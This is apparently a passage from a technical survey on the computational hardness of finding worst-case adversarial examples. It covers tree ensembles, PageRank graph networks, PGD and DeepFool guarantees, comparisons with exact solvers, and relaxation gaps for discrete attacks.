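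On real data, the rounding made very little difference. Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets and compared their method with an exact solver that can take exponential time. They measured the verified error, the share of test examples that the model gets wrong or that the method cannot prove robust. For distinguishing handwritten 1s from 5s, this error was 3.35% with the table and 3.30% with the exact solver. The table was 40 to 120 times faster, but these small ensembles were not among the hard instances, and the exact solver needed only about a tenth of a second per example.

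The sorting method for tamper counts gives exact error rates rather than bounds. On a breast-cancer dataset, changing a single feature raised the model's error to 95.62%. The model's designers had trained it to resist small changes to every feature, but this evidently gave little protection against one large change.

### Trees that share features

A full decision tree applies several tests in a row, and each of its leaves covers a box-shaped region of inputs. An attacker can find the smallest input change that makes a single tree misclassify by measuring the distance from the input to every box with a wrong label. This is efficient for any ℓp budget.

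Ensembles of such trees are harder to attack. In 2016, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues proved that attacking them is NP-complete, even if each feature has a separate limit. The difficulty comes from the model, because the same change to a feature may help the attack on one tree and hinder it on another.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that decide by majority vote. A feature has the value 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree makes a mistake if the feature drops to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which is out of reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both, so the majority vote is safe. Someone who tested the trees separately would find two of the three vulnerable and might wrongly conclude that the ensemble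 was too.

Calzavara and colleagues avoid such conflicts with large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the budget. A feature can move by at most k in either direction, so it can cross thresholds in only one tree. (With a tamper count, a changed feature can take any value, so the trees must not share any features.) Attacks on different trees then use different features, and the attacker can combine them without interference.

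To overturn a majority vote, the attacker finds the smallest change that fools each individual tree, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and attacks just over half of them, starting with the smallest. If five trees need changes of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, overturning the vote takes a total change of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. This method is exact for any ℓp budget. The changes differ in size, as item weights do in the knapsack problem, but every tree has one vote, so a tree that needs a smaller change is always the better choice.

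The condition is hard to satisfy, however. In the ordinary random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees violated it. Finding a large-spread subset of a given size in an existing forest is NP-hard. Their training method therefore moves thresholds apart as well as discarding trees, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

Many popular tree ensembles add up scores instead of counting votes. Fooling one tree may then change the total more than fooling another, so the attacker again faces a knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves that large-spread ensembles of this kind are still easy to attack exactly under separate limits on each feature, but NP-hard to attack under a total-change budget. The hardness proof starts from subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. For each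 number in the list, it builds a stump that takes a change of almost exactly that size to cross and raises the score by the same number. If both the budget and the required rise in score equal the target, an attack succeeds only by crossing stumps whose numbers add up to the target.

They also state that the problem is NP-hard for tamper counts, but their proof does not show this. The proof represents the number s with s separate features, so a ten-digit number would need billions of features, and the translation does not run in polynomial time. Their own dynamic programme solves this case in polynomial time, because an attacker never needs a tamper count larger than the number of features.

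### Edge flips in a PageRank network

When an attacker flips edges in a graph, each flip usually uses one unit of the budget, so the attacker doesn't have to weigh flips that use different amounts. A shared budget can still make the problem hard because the effects of the flips depend on one another. The graph networks studied by Bojchevski and Günnemann clearly show the difference between local and global budgets.

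These networks use PageRank, a method originally developed for ranking web pages. A neural network first gives each node a score for every label, based only on that node's own features. To classify a target node, the model averages all the nodes' scores for each label, weighting each node by how often a random walker starting at the target visits it. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing link with probability α (0.85 in the experiments) and otherwise jumps back to the target.

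The attacker wants the walker to spend more time at nodes that favour a particular wrong label. Let a node's reward rᵢ be its score for the wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The node's value xᵢ is the total reward that a walker starting there expects to collect before the next jump:

xᵢ = rᵢ + α × (the average value of the nodes that i links to)

Suppose the attacker may flip up to b_v outgoing edges at each node v, with no limit for the whole graph. Policy iteration, a standard method for problems with a choice to make in every state, then finds the optimal graph:

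1. Start with any set of flips and solve the equations for the values of all nodes.
2. Score every possible flip. Adding a link from i to j scores xⱼ minus the average value of the nodes that i currently links to. Removing a link scores that average minus xⱼ.
3. At each node, select the flips to the original graph with the highest positive scores, up to the node's budget.
4. Recalculate the values and repeat until the selection stays the same.

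For example, a node links to two others with values 2 and 4, and the attacker may flip one of its edges. The average is 3, so adding a link to a node with value 4.5 scores 1.5, and removing the link to the node with value 2 scores 1. The method adds the link, which raises the average to 3.5. The addition now scores only 1 and the removal 1.5, so the method undoes the addition and makes the removal instead. If the other nodes' values stay the same, the average is now 4, the best that one flip can achieve, and the next round changes nothing.

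The choices at different nodes do not conflict, because raising one node's value can only raise the values of nodes that lead to it. A single graph therefore maximises all the values at once, and it is the worst case for every target node with the same pair of labels. In a citation network with 2,995 papers and seven labels, at most 49 runs give the exact worst case for every paper. With 10,000 edges open to attack, the method needed a few rounds and finished within seconds.

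The third step is also simpler when every change costs the same. Schuchardt and colleagues let adding an edge cost more or less than deleting one, which turns this step into a knapsack problem at each node, even without a budget for the whole graph. With only two different costs, the problem is still easy to solve, because the attacker can take the best additions and the best deletions for each possible number of each.

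### One budget for the whole graph

With a global budget of B flips, each flip used at one node leaves fewer for the others, and its effect depends on where the other flips send the walker. The best flips can therefore no longer be chosen separately at each node.

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the general problem is hard by showing that it includes Link Building, the problem of choosing k new links to a web page so as to raise its PageRank as much as possible. Martin Olsen had proved in 2010 that Link Building is hard, using the problem of finding k nodes in a graph with no links between them. Three consequences follow for the problem with a global budget:

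- It is NP-hard.
- It is W[1]-hard. Under a standard assumption, no method can confine the effect of k to a separate factor and keep a fixed power of the graph's size, such as 2ᵏ × n³.
- It has no fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would get as close to the optimum as one liked, in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the precision required.

Knapsack has such a scheme, so the PageRank problem is harder in this respect, even though all its flips use the same amount of the budget. The result does not rule out an algorithm that guarantees some fixed fraction of the optimum, and researchers have found one for Link Building.

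In Link Building, the walker jumps to a random node rather than back to one target, so the proof does not directly cover an attack on a single node. The proof extends to this case if the target has fixed links to all the other nodes and none of them links back. The walker's first step after each jump then lands on a random node, and from there the problem is the same as Link Building.

For the global budget, Bojchevski and Günnemann calculate a bound instead. They write the problem with an on-off variable for each edge, then replace these variables with a single linear condition that can be handled efficiently. Under this condition, a flip at node i counts against the budget as the walker's visits to i divided by an upper limit on those visits, rather than as one. Flips at nodes that the walker visits less often than this limit therefore use too little of the budget, and the calculation may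 overestimate what the attacker can do. If the prediction survives anyway, it is certainly robust. If not, the model may or may not be vulnerable.

### When checking everything works

These hardness results concern budgets that can grow with the input. If the attacker can make only a small, fixed number k of n possible changes, trying every combination takes roughly nᵏ runs of the model. This search finds the best attack on any model, including a neural network, because it does not rely on how the changes interact. Schuchardt and colleagues mention that brute force is viable for very small budgets in one of their graph certificates.

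Enumeration quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 possible edge flips and a million graphs tested per second, checking all pairs takes half a second and all triples less than three minutes, but sets of four take about 11.5 hours and sets of five about three months. W[1]-hardness suggests that, for the PageRank problem, no algorithm can keep the exponent in the running time from growing with k. Enumeration also requires a finite list of changes. If the attacker can set a chosen feature to any real number, listing the possible sets of features still leaves a search over their values.

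The table gives the difficulty of finding the exact worst case for each combination of model and budget.

| Model | Budget | Difficulty of the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stumps | Separate limit on each feature | Polynomial |
| Decision stumps | Tamper count | Polynomial, by sorting |
| Decision stumps | Total change (ℓp, finite p > 0) | NP-complete |
| Single decision tree | Any ℓp | Polynomial |
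| General tree ensemble | Any ℓp | NP-complete |
| Large-spread trees, majority vote | Any ℓp | Polynomial, by sorting |
| Large-spread trees, added scores | Separate limit on each feature | Polynomial |
| Large-spread trees, added scores | Tamper count | Polynomial, by dynamic programming |
| Large-spread trees, added scores | Total change (ℓp, whole p ≥ 1) | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial if costs are whole numbers |
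| PageRank network | Edge flips per node | Polynomial, by policy iteration |
| PageRank network | Edge flips across the whole graph | NP-hard and W[1]-hard; no fully polynomial approximation scheme |
| Any model with n possible discrete changes | At most k changes, with k fixed | About nᵏ runs of the model |

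## What PGD and DeepFool guarantee

PGD and DeepFool both follow gradients, but PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. PGD is mathematically guaranteed to approach a point where following the gradient gives no further improvement, and DeepFool is guaranteed to find the smallest change if the model's decision boundaries are linear. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case on a general network.

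### How PGD works

PGD repeats two operations. It takes a step that should raise the loss, and if the step leads outside the feasible set, it moves to the nearest feasible point. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced a widely used collection of attacks called AutoAttack, the update is:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + η ∇L(xₜ))

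Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the feasible set with the nearest point inside it. For common budgets, the projection is easy to compute. If each pixel may change by at most 0.03 and one moves from 0.50 to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53. If the budget limits the length of the whole change, the projection shortens a change that is too long without altering its direction.

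The version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues popularised uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. This suits a separate limit on each pixel, because a pixel with a small gradient can still move as far as the limit allows. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, note that this differs slightly from PGD in optimisation textbooks, which uses the gradient itself.

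### What convergence means

A feasible input is a stationary point if the loss has no positive slope in any direction that stays inside the feasible set. Away from the edge of the set, this means the gradient is zero. At the edge, the gradient may also point outwards. If the loss is differentiable, the worst-case input is always a stationary point, but so is every other local maximum, and a point with the lowest possible loss can be one too.

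The standard guarantee for PGD needs three conditions:

- The feasible set is bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
- The loss is smooth. For some constant K, moving a distance s changes the gradient by at most K × s.
- The step size η is at most 1/K.

A PGD step of length s then raises the loss by at least s²/(2η). The loss is bounded above on a bounded set, so the steps must shrink towards zero, and any point PGD converges to is stationary.

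This argument does not cover fixed-length sign steps, which can jump back and forth across a maximum. It also does not cover discrete inputs, because a set of separate points is not convex. An attacker using PGD on discrete inputs must first enlarge the feasible set and later round the result, which can undo part of the attack.

Chen and colleagues prove how fast a related attack approaches a stationary point. Their attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection:

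1. Compute the gradient at the current input. (Chen and colleagues average it with earlier gradients, which makes the steps steadier.)
2. Find the feasible input that would have the highest loss if the loss were linear. With a separate limit on each pixel, this input changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient.
3. Move part of the way towards that input.

They measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest value of ∇L(x) · (z − x) over all feasible z. This is the improvement that a linear approximation at x predicts for the best feasible input. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x is stationary. After T steps, the smallest gap so far is at most

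√(2CKD²h / T)

where D is the largest distance between two feasible inputs, h is the difference between the highest feasible loss and the loss at the start, and C depends on how much the attack averages its gradients. To halve the bound, the attacker needs four times as many steps.

The bound limits the gap, not how far the loss is below its maximum over the feasible inputs. If the loss were concave, meaning that it never curved upwards, the linear approximation would never underestimate the loss elsewhere. A gap of 0.01 would then prove that no feasible input had a loss more than 0.01 higher. Neural network losses are not concave in general, so even a gap of zero does not limit how much higher the loss could be at another feasible input.

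Smoothness is also doubtful, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that general networks do not satisfy the condition, but cite evidence that some common design choices make the loss smoother.

### PGD on a ring of four inputs

The maximum-cut network gives a small example of what can go wrong. With four nodes in a ring, it computes

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|

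where each input lies between 0 and 1. Suppose PGD starts from (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), where g is 1.6. An input's gradient is 2 if the input is above both its neighbours, −2 if it is below both, and 0 if it lies between them. The gradient here is therefore (2, 0, 0, −2), and one step of size 0.05 leads to (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0), where g is 2.

The gradient is still (2, 0, 0, −2), but x₁ can't rise above 1 and x₄ can't fall below 0, so the projection undoes every further step. The Frank-Wolfe gap is zero, so the attack has converged. But g reaches 4 at (0, 1, 0, 1), twice the value PGD found.

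No nearby point has a higher g, because g equals 2(x₁ − x₄) as long as the coordinates keep their order. Moving x₂ down and x₃ up nevertheless reaches the optimum without ever lowering g, which stays at 2 until they cross and then rises to 4 at (1, 0, 1, 0). PGD never follows this path because the gradient is zero with respect to both x₂ and x₃.

PGD does even worse when it starts from the middle of the box, with all inputs at ½. There, g is 0, its lowest possible value, and every ReLU in the network is exactly at its corner. Standard software sets the slope at the corner to zero, so PGD does not move. Attackers often start from a random feasible point, which avoids this problem.

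### How DeepFool works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a model that has two labels and a straight boundary between them. Let f(x) be the correct label's lead, meaning its score minus the other label's score. The lead of such a model has the form f(x) = w · x + b, and the attacker wants the shortest change r that brings it to zero. This requires

w · r = −f(x)

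The product w · r can be at most ‖w‖ × ‖r‖ in size, where ‖ ‖ denotes length. Any successful change must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. A change reaches this minimum only if it is parallel to w, which gives

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

If w is (3, 4) and the lead is 10, the step is −10 × (3, 4)/25 = (−1.2, −1.6). It reduces the lead by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, which reaches the boundary, and its length, 2, is the shortest possible.

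For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current input, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. When the input is a single number, this is Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. The steps often end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change to the input by 2% to cross it.

If there are more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong label's boundary and steps towards the nearest. Suppose the correct label leads one wrong label by 1 point, and that lead falls by 1 point per unit of distance. It leads another by 3 points, but that lead falls by 6 points per unit. The estimated distances are 1 and 0.5, so DeepFool steps towards the second label's boundary. The estimates are exact if all the scores are linear.

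On a network, the estimate depends on the slope at the current input, and the slope may change further away. Consider a model with one input and the lead

f(x) = 1 − x − 6 · ReLU(−x − 0.25)

At x = 0, the lead is 1 and the slope is −1, so DeepFool steps to x = 1, where the lead is zero, and stops just beyond it. But the lead is also zero at x = −0.5, half as far away. Moving left from 0 first raises the lead to 1.25 at x = −0.25. There the ReLU switches on and the lead starts to fall by 5 per unit of distance, a change that the slope at 0 does not reflect.

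Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and state that it may not find the smallest change. Their evidence that it comes close was a comparison with other attacks. On one MNIST network, DeepFool's changes averaged 20% of the length of the original image and took 0.11 seconds per image to compute. Changes from Szegedy and colleagues' method averaged 25% and took more than 4 seconds. The comparison showed that DeepFool found smaller changes than the other attacks, but not how close those changes were to the minimum.

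### Running PGD many times

One remedy for local optima is to run the attack from many starting points. Mądry and colleagues did this with 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR10 images. The loss levelled off quickly in each run, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. However, the inputs that the runs found were about as far apart as random points in the feasible set. The loss was lower between two of these inputs than at either one, so they were separate local maxima with similar losses.

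Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks relying only on gradients were unlikely to find much higher peaks in the loss, though they said their experiments did not rule out isolated ones. They compared resistance to such attacks with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power rather than all conceivable attackers.

The ring network shows how agreement among restarts can mislead. Its four inputs can be ordered by value in 24 ways. In eight of these, two opposite inputs are both higher than the other two, and PGD reaches 4. In the other 16, it stops at 2. A random start therefore finds the optimum a third of the time, and the probability that ten starts all miss it is only 1.7%.

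Suppose a network adds up 196 separate rings. It has 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and its maximum is 784. A random start finds the best value on about a third of the rings, for a total of about 523. The standard deviation is only 13, so 100,000 starts would almost certainly all end below 600, far short of the maximum. The results would form a narrow cluster without outliers, even though they came from widely separated inputs.

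On trained networks, the agreement that Mądry and colleagues found is good evidence that their attack was hard to improve with the same method. But random starts find a peak only as often as they land in the region that leads to it. In 784 dimensions, that region can be wide in every direction and still have a tiny volume. For example, a box 98% as wide as the feasible set in each direction fills about one ten-millionth of the set's volume.

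Small differences in loss can also decide whether an attack succeeds. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 reduced a CIFAR10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%, although on a subset of 1,000 images. The effect of more steps alone would have suggested that the attack could not be improved further.

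### Comparisons with the true optimum

For small networks, exact solvers can measure how much an attack missed. Two groups published such measurements in 2017, one comparing the size of the smallest change and the other the number of vulnerable images.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to get the desired label. They tried to get each of ten MNIST images labelled as each of the other nine digits. They then used an exact solver to find the size of the smallest successful change to within 0.001, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

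With a separate limit on each pixel, the exact solver's perturbations were on average about 12% smaller than the attack's, both for an ordinary network and for one trained to resist attacks. These averages include only the cases the solver finished, which were 38 of 90 for the ordinary network and 81 of 90 for the other. Each network had fewer than 100 hidden units.

In many cases, the gap was larger than the average. The true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because the gradient had first led away from it. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the known optimum, the attack found it. Random moves did not help much, but they are the only option in practice because an attacker does not know the optimum.

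Later attacks left similar gaps. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) applied AutoAttack to 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, then used an exact solver to search for smaller changes. The solver found them in 53.3% of the 120 cases, and they were smaller by 26.3% on average and 58% at most. Marro and Lombardi's seven attacks together came much closer to the optimum on the cases that their solver finished, so the gap evidently depends on the model and on which cases one counts.

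Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted the vulnerable images that PGD missed. They described each ReLU with linear conditions and one on-off variable a. If the ReLU's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its output y must satisfy:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z;
- y ≤ u × a;
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces y to 0, and setting a to 1 forces y to equal z. The solver searches the on-off patterns of the ReLUs. A ReLU that cannot switch within the feasible set needs no variable. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image needed a variable, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average.

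The solver reached a definite answer for every test image on four MNIST networks of this design, each trained to resist a different size of change. The last column of the table counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Limit per pixel | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
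| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD was most likely to fail on an image when the smallest successful change was only just within the limit. Tjeng and colleagues explain this using basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which PGD reaches a successful input. If successful inputs make up only a small part of the feasible set, their basins are likely to be small too.

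The one-input model for which DeepFool gave a misleading result shows this effect. With a limit of 0.51, PGD succeeds only if it starts to the left of −0.25, which happens in 25% of random starts. With a limit of 0.9, 36% of random starts succeed. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one could train a network to look robust under PGD when it is not, by making the smallest successful changes lie just within the limit.

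Exact solvers can also serve as attacks. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) search the on-off patterns of the network's ReLUs instead of the inputs. Their method splits the problem by fixing some ReLUs on or off, then computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead in each part. A part with a positive bound contains no successful attack, so the method discards it. Among the remaining parts, it concentrates on those with the lowest bounds. It also collects inputs from faster attacks that almost fool the network, and fixes the ReLUs that are in the same state for many of those inputs.

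This search found adversarial examples that attacks on the input had missed. Zhang's conference talk on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, presented cases that no verifier could prove robust and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts could break. A version that returned to the parts it had skipped would be a complete verifier, but Zhang and colleagues note that it would often need an infeasible amount of time and memory.

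### Recent studies of PGD's failures

PGD can also fail because a model's gradients are a poor guide to inputs that fool it, even when such inputs are easy to find by other means. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The model picked a label partly at random and received a reward if the label was correct. A six-layer network trained this way on CIFAR10 had 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after ordinary training.

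Most of this gain came from the attack's weakness. Adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained network also fooled the new one, so PGD had missed successful inputs within the budget. Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that were smaller and kept changing direction. For attacks that use only the gradient's signs, the changes in direction probably matter more than the smaller size, since the gradient's size doesn't affect the length of their steps.

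An attack that progresses smoothly has not necessarily succeeded either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images per model. Among models trained to resist attacks, the average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were much alike, even though the models' accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished the models better. A loss curve that levels off may show that PGD has converged, but it is a poor measure of how vulnerable the model is.

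In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) looked for local optima without using gradients. Their search brightened random pixels until the label changed, then reduced each change as far as possible. Because runs with different random seeds altered different pixels and reached different final scores, Zarzecki and Arabas concluded that the problem has many local optima. The conclusion is plausible, but the different scores are weak evidence for it. The search stopped raising its score as soon as the label changed, so many runs may have ended before reaching any local optimum of that score.

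### AttackBench's optimality score

Exact solutions are rarely available for large models, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares each attack with the best result that any attack found. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on models for the image datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each attack could use the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

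For each image, they record the smallest successful change that an attack finds. A model's accuracy falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under the curve of accuracy against budget. The optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area for the best results of all attacks combined. Both areas run from a budget of zero to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the combined results fool the model on every image.

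Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and two attacks find successful changes of the following sizes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2.67 | 3 | 2.33 |

The area under each curve is the average size of the changes, and ε₀ is 4. Attack A scores (4 − 2.67)/(4 − 2.33), or 80%, and attack B scores 60%. But the true minimum could be smaller than the best change found. If it were half as large for each image, the same formula would give attack A 40% and attack B 0%. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the collection did better on any image. The score would still be 100% if all the attacks had missed much smaller changes.

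The number of attacks strengthens the comparison, but the attacks are not independent. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together. Cinà and colleagues describe their reference as an empirical estimate and the true optimum as unknown.

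The score is still useful for detecting poor attacks, since an attack that scores 50% is not optimal. When the change to each pixel was limited separately, the best version of PGD scored 93.2% on the CIFAR10 models, and a variant that adjusts its step size scored 97.5%. The lowest-scoring version of DeepFool scored only 46.8%. On ImageNet, two implementations of the PGD variant that adjusts its step size scored 97% and 39.1%, apparently because their default loss functions differed. No attack scored 100% on average across the models, so combining attacks gave better results than using any single one.

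PGD did much worse when the budget limited the number of changed pixels. A version adapted to this budget scored 66.7% on CIFAR10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, while the best attack, σ-zero, scored over 98% on both. Each changed pixel could still take any value in its range, but the attack had to choose which pixels to change, and the set of images with at most k changed pixels is not convex.

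## Continuous relaxations and the gap they open

To use gradient methods such as PGD on discrete inputs, attackers often relax the problem, letting each discrete choice take intermediate values until a final rounding step. But the attacker cannot produce these intermediate inputs, and the model may behave differently on them, so a high loss on one does not show that any feasible input has a high loss.

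### From discrete choices to numbers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, relax an attack on the edges of a graph. Each pair of nodes gets a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker flips the edge between them and 0 if not. A graph with N nodes has n = N(N − 1)/2 such pairs. With a budget of B flips, the discrete problem is:

maximise L(s), where each sᵢ is 0 or 1 and s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ B

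The relaxed problem lets each sᵢ be any number from 0 to 1 and keeps the same budget. If sᵢ is 0.3, a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3, and the weight of an existing edge falls from 1 to 0.7. Graph networks mostly add up information from neighbouring nodes, so they can usually process fractional edges without modification.

Because the budget is a linear constraint, the relaxed feasible set is convex and the projection in PGD is simple. After each gradient step, the attacker clips the variables to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped values add up to more than the budget B, the attacker instead subtracts the same amount from every variable before clipping, choosing the amount that makes the total equal B. With a budget of 1, for example, subtracting 0.3 from (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) gives (0.6, 0.4, -0.1), which is clipped to (0.6, 0.4, 0).

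A choice among several words needs a list of nonnegative weights, one per word, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists, called a simplex, is a line segment for two words and a triangle for three, and each corner stands for a single word. Language models convert every word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a soft word is a weighted average of embeddings.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses separate variables for which words to change and what to change them to. The first set adds up to at most k, the number of words the attacker may change, and the replacement weights at each position add up to 1. If the variable for changing a word is 0.5 and its two possible replacements have weights 0.6 and 0.4, the soft word is 0.5 of the original, 0.3 of the first replacement and 0.2 of the second.

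If every edge flip uses one unit of a whole-number budget, the corners of the relaxed set are exactly the feasible discrete inputs. A linear loss would reach its maximum at a corner, so the relaxed and discrete problems would have the same maximum. If flips use different amounts of the budget, some corners may be fractional, as in the knapsack example where the best mixture included four fifths of a change. With a neural network, the relaxed maximum can be higher than the discrete one even when all the corners are discrete, because the loss is not linear.

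### The loss of an average and the average loss

A soft value of 0.5 can mean half of a change or a 50% probability of making the whole change. In the first case, the model receives an average input, and the attack measures the loss on that input, L(E[x]), where E is the average over the random choice. In the second case, the model receives only discrete inputs, and the attack measures their average loss, E[L(x)].

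Consider a single choice, x, and the loss

L(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|

A small ReLU network can compute this as 1 − max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2x). Both discrete inputs score 0, so the attacker can achieve nothing. The two readings of a soft value p give very different results:

| Soft value p | Loss of the average input, L(E[x]) | Average loss, E[L(x)] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
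| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient ascent on the loss of the average input reaches a loss of 1 at p = 0.5, which appears to be a perfect attack, but rounding 0.5 up or down gives a loss of 0. The relaxation gap, which is the best relaxed value minus the best discrete value, is therefore 1.

The expected loss has no such gap if there is no budget. If the choices are independent, the expected loss is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed, so moving that probability to 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher loss, never lowers it. Repeating this for each choice in turn produces a discrete input at least as harmful as the average. Finding the best probabilities is still as hard as the original problem, because the two problems have the same maximum.

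Optimising the expected loss also requires estimating its gradient from random discrete inputs. The estimate can be made correct on average, but *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes its variance as prohibitive for outputs with hundreds or thousands of parts. This is one reason to work with soft inputs, even though the loss on a soft input is a different quantity from the expected loss.

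### How a budget reopens the gap

Suppose that the loss is 1 if two items, A and B, both change, and 0 otherwise. The budget allows only one change, so every feasible input scores 0. If the attacker changes each item independently with probability ½, the probabilities add up to 1 and satisfy the relaxed budget. The possible results are:

| Change | Probability | Loss | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
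| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| A only | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| B only | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 0.25 | 1 | No |

The expected loss is 0.25, and all of it comes from an input that the attacker is not allowed to use. The linear constraint limits the average number of changes, not the number in each sample. This problem is also common with larger budgets. If the budget is ten flips and each of 1,000 edges has a flip probability of 0.01, about 42% of samples contain more than ten flips.

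The argument that worked without a budget fails here because raising one probability to 1 means lowering the other to 0. In the example, the expected loss is the product of the two probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. In general, this kind of gap arises only when changes reinforce each other. If changes have diminishing returns, as Lei and colleagues assume for their greedy text attack, the attacker can again reach a discrete input without lowering the expected loss, by shifting probability from one item to another in whichever direction is better.

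Using a distribution that contains only feasible inputs removes the gap for any loss, because the average loss over feasible inputs can never exceed the highest loss among them. In the example, the attacker could toss a coin to choose either A or B. Each item still changes with probability ½, but both never change together, and the expected loss is 0. However, such a distribution may need a separate probability for every feasible input, and there are far too many to list. Drawing the changes independently and discarding samples that exceed the budget avoids the list, but the expected loss then depends on the probabilities in a more complicated way.

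### Edge probabilities in graph attacks

Many graph attacks treat a soft value both as a fractional edge and as a probability. Xu and colleagues maximise the loss on the graph with fractional edges, then treat the fractions as probabilities, sample discrete graphs from them, and keep the most harmful one within the budget. They call the result near-optimal but do not prove it. The relaxed loss alone could not guarantee this, because the search optimises L(E[x]), while the harm each sample does is measured by the loss on a discrete graph.

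Later attacks adapt this approach to other kinds of graph. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) considers networks in which two nodes may share several edges. Relaxing the adjacency matrix would merge these parallel edges, so the attack gives each edge its own probability of being redirected and a probability for each possible new destination. It keeps the expected number of redirected edges within the budget during the search, then enforces the actual limit when it samples discrete graphs at the end.

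*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) leaves the budget out of the search. The attacker adds nodes to a training graph and later asks the model's owner to delete them, which damages the model. Each possible edge of an added node has an unrestricted score, which a sigmoid function converts to a number between 0 and 1. After the search, the method keeps only the B highest-scoring edges of each added node. The search may therefore rely on many weak edges at once, most of which the attacker then has to discard.

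They avoid projecting at every step because rounding would erase small updates. An edge that had moved from 0 to 0.2 would return to 0 each time. This is a good reason not to round during the search, but it does not apply to the projection in Xu and colleagues' attack, which can leave an edge at 0.2.

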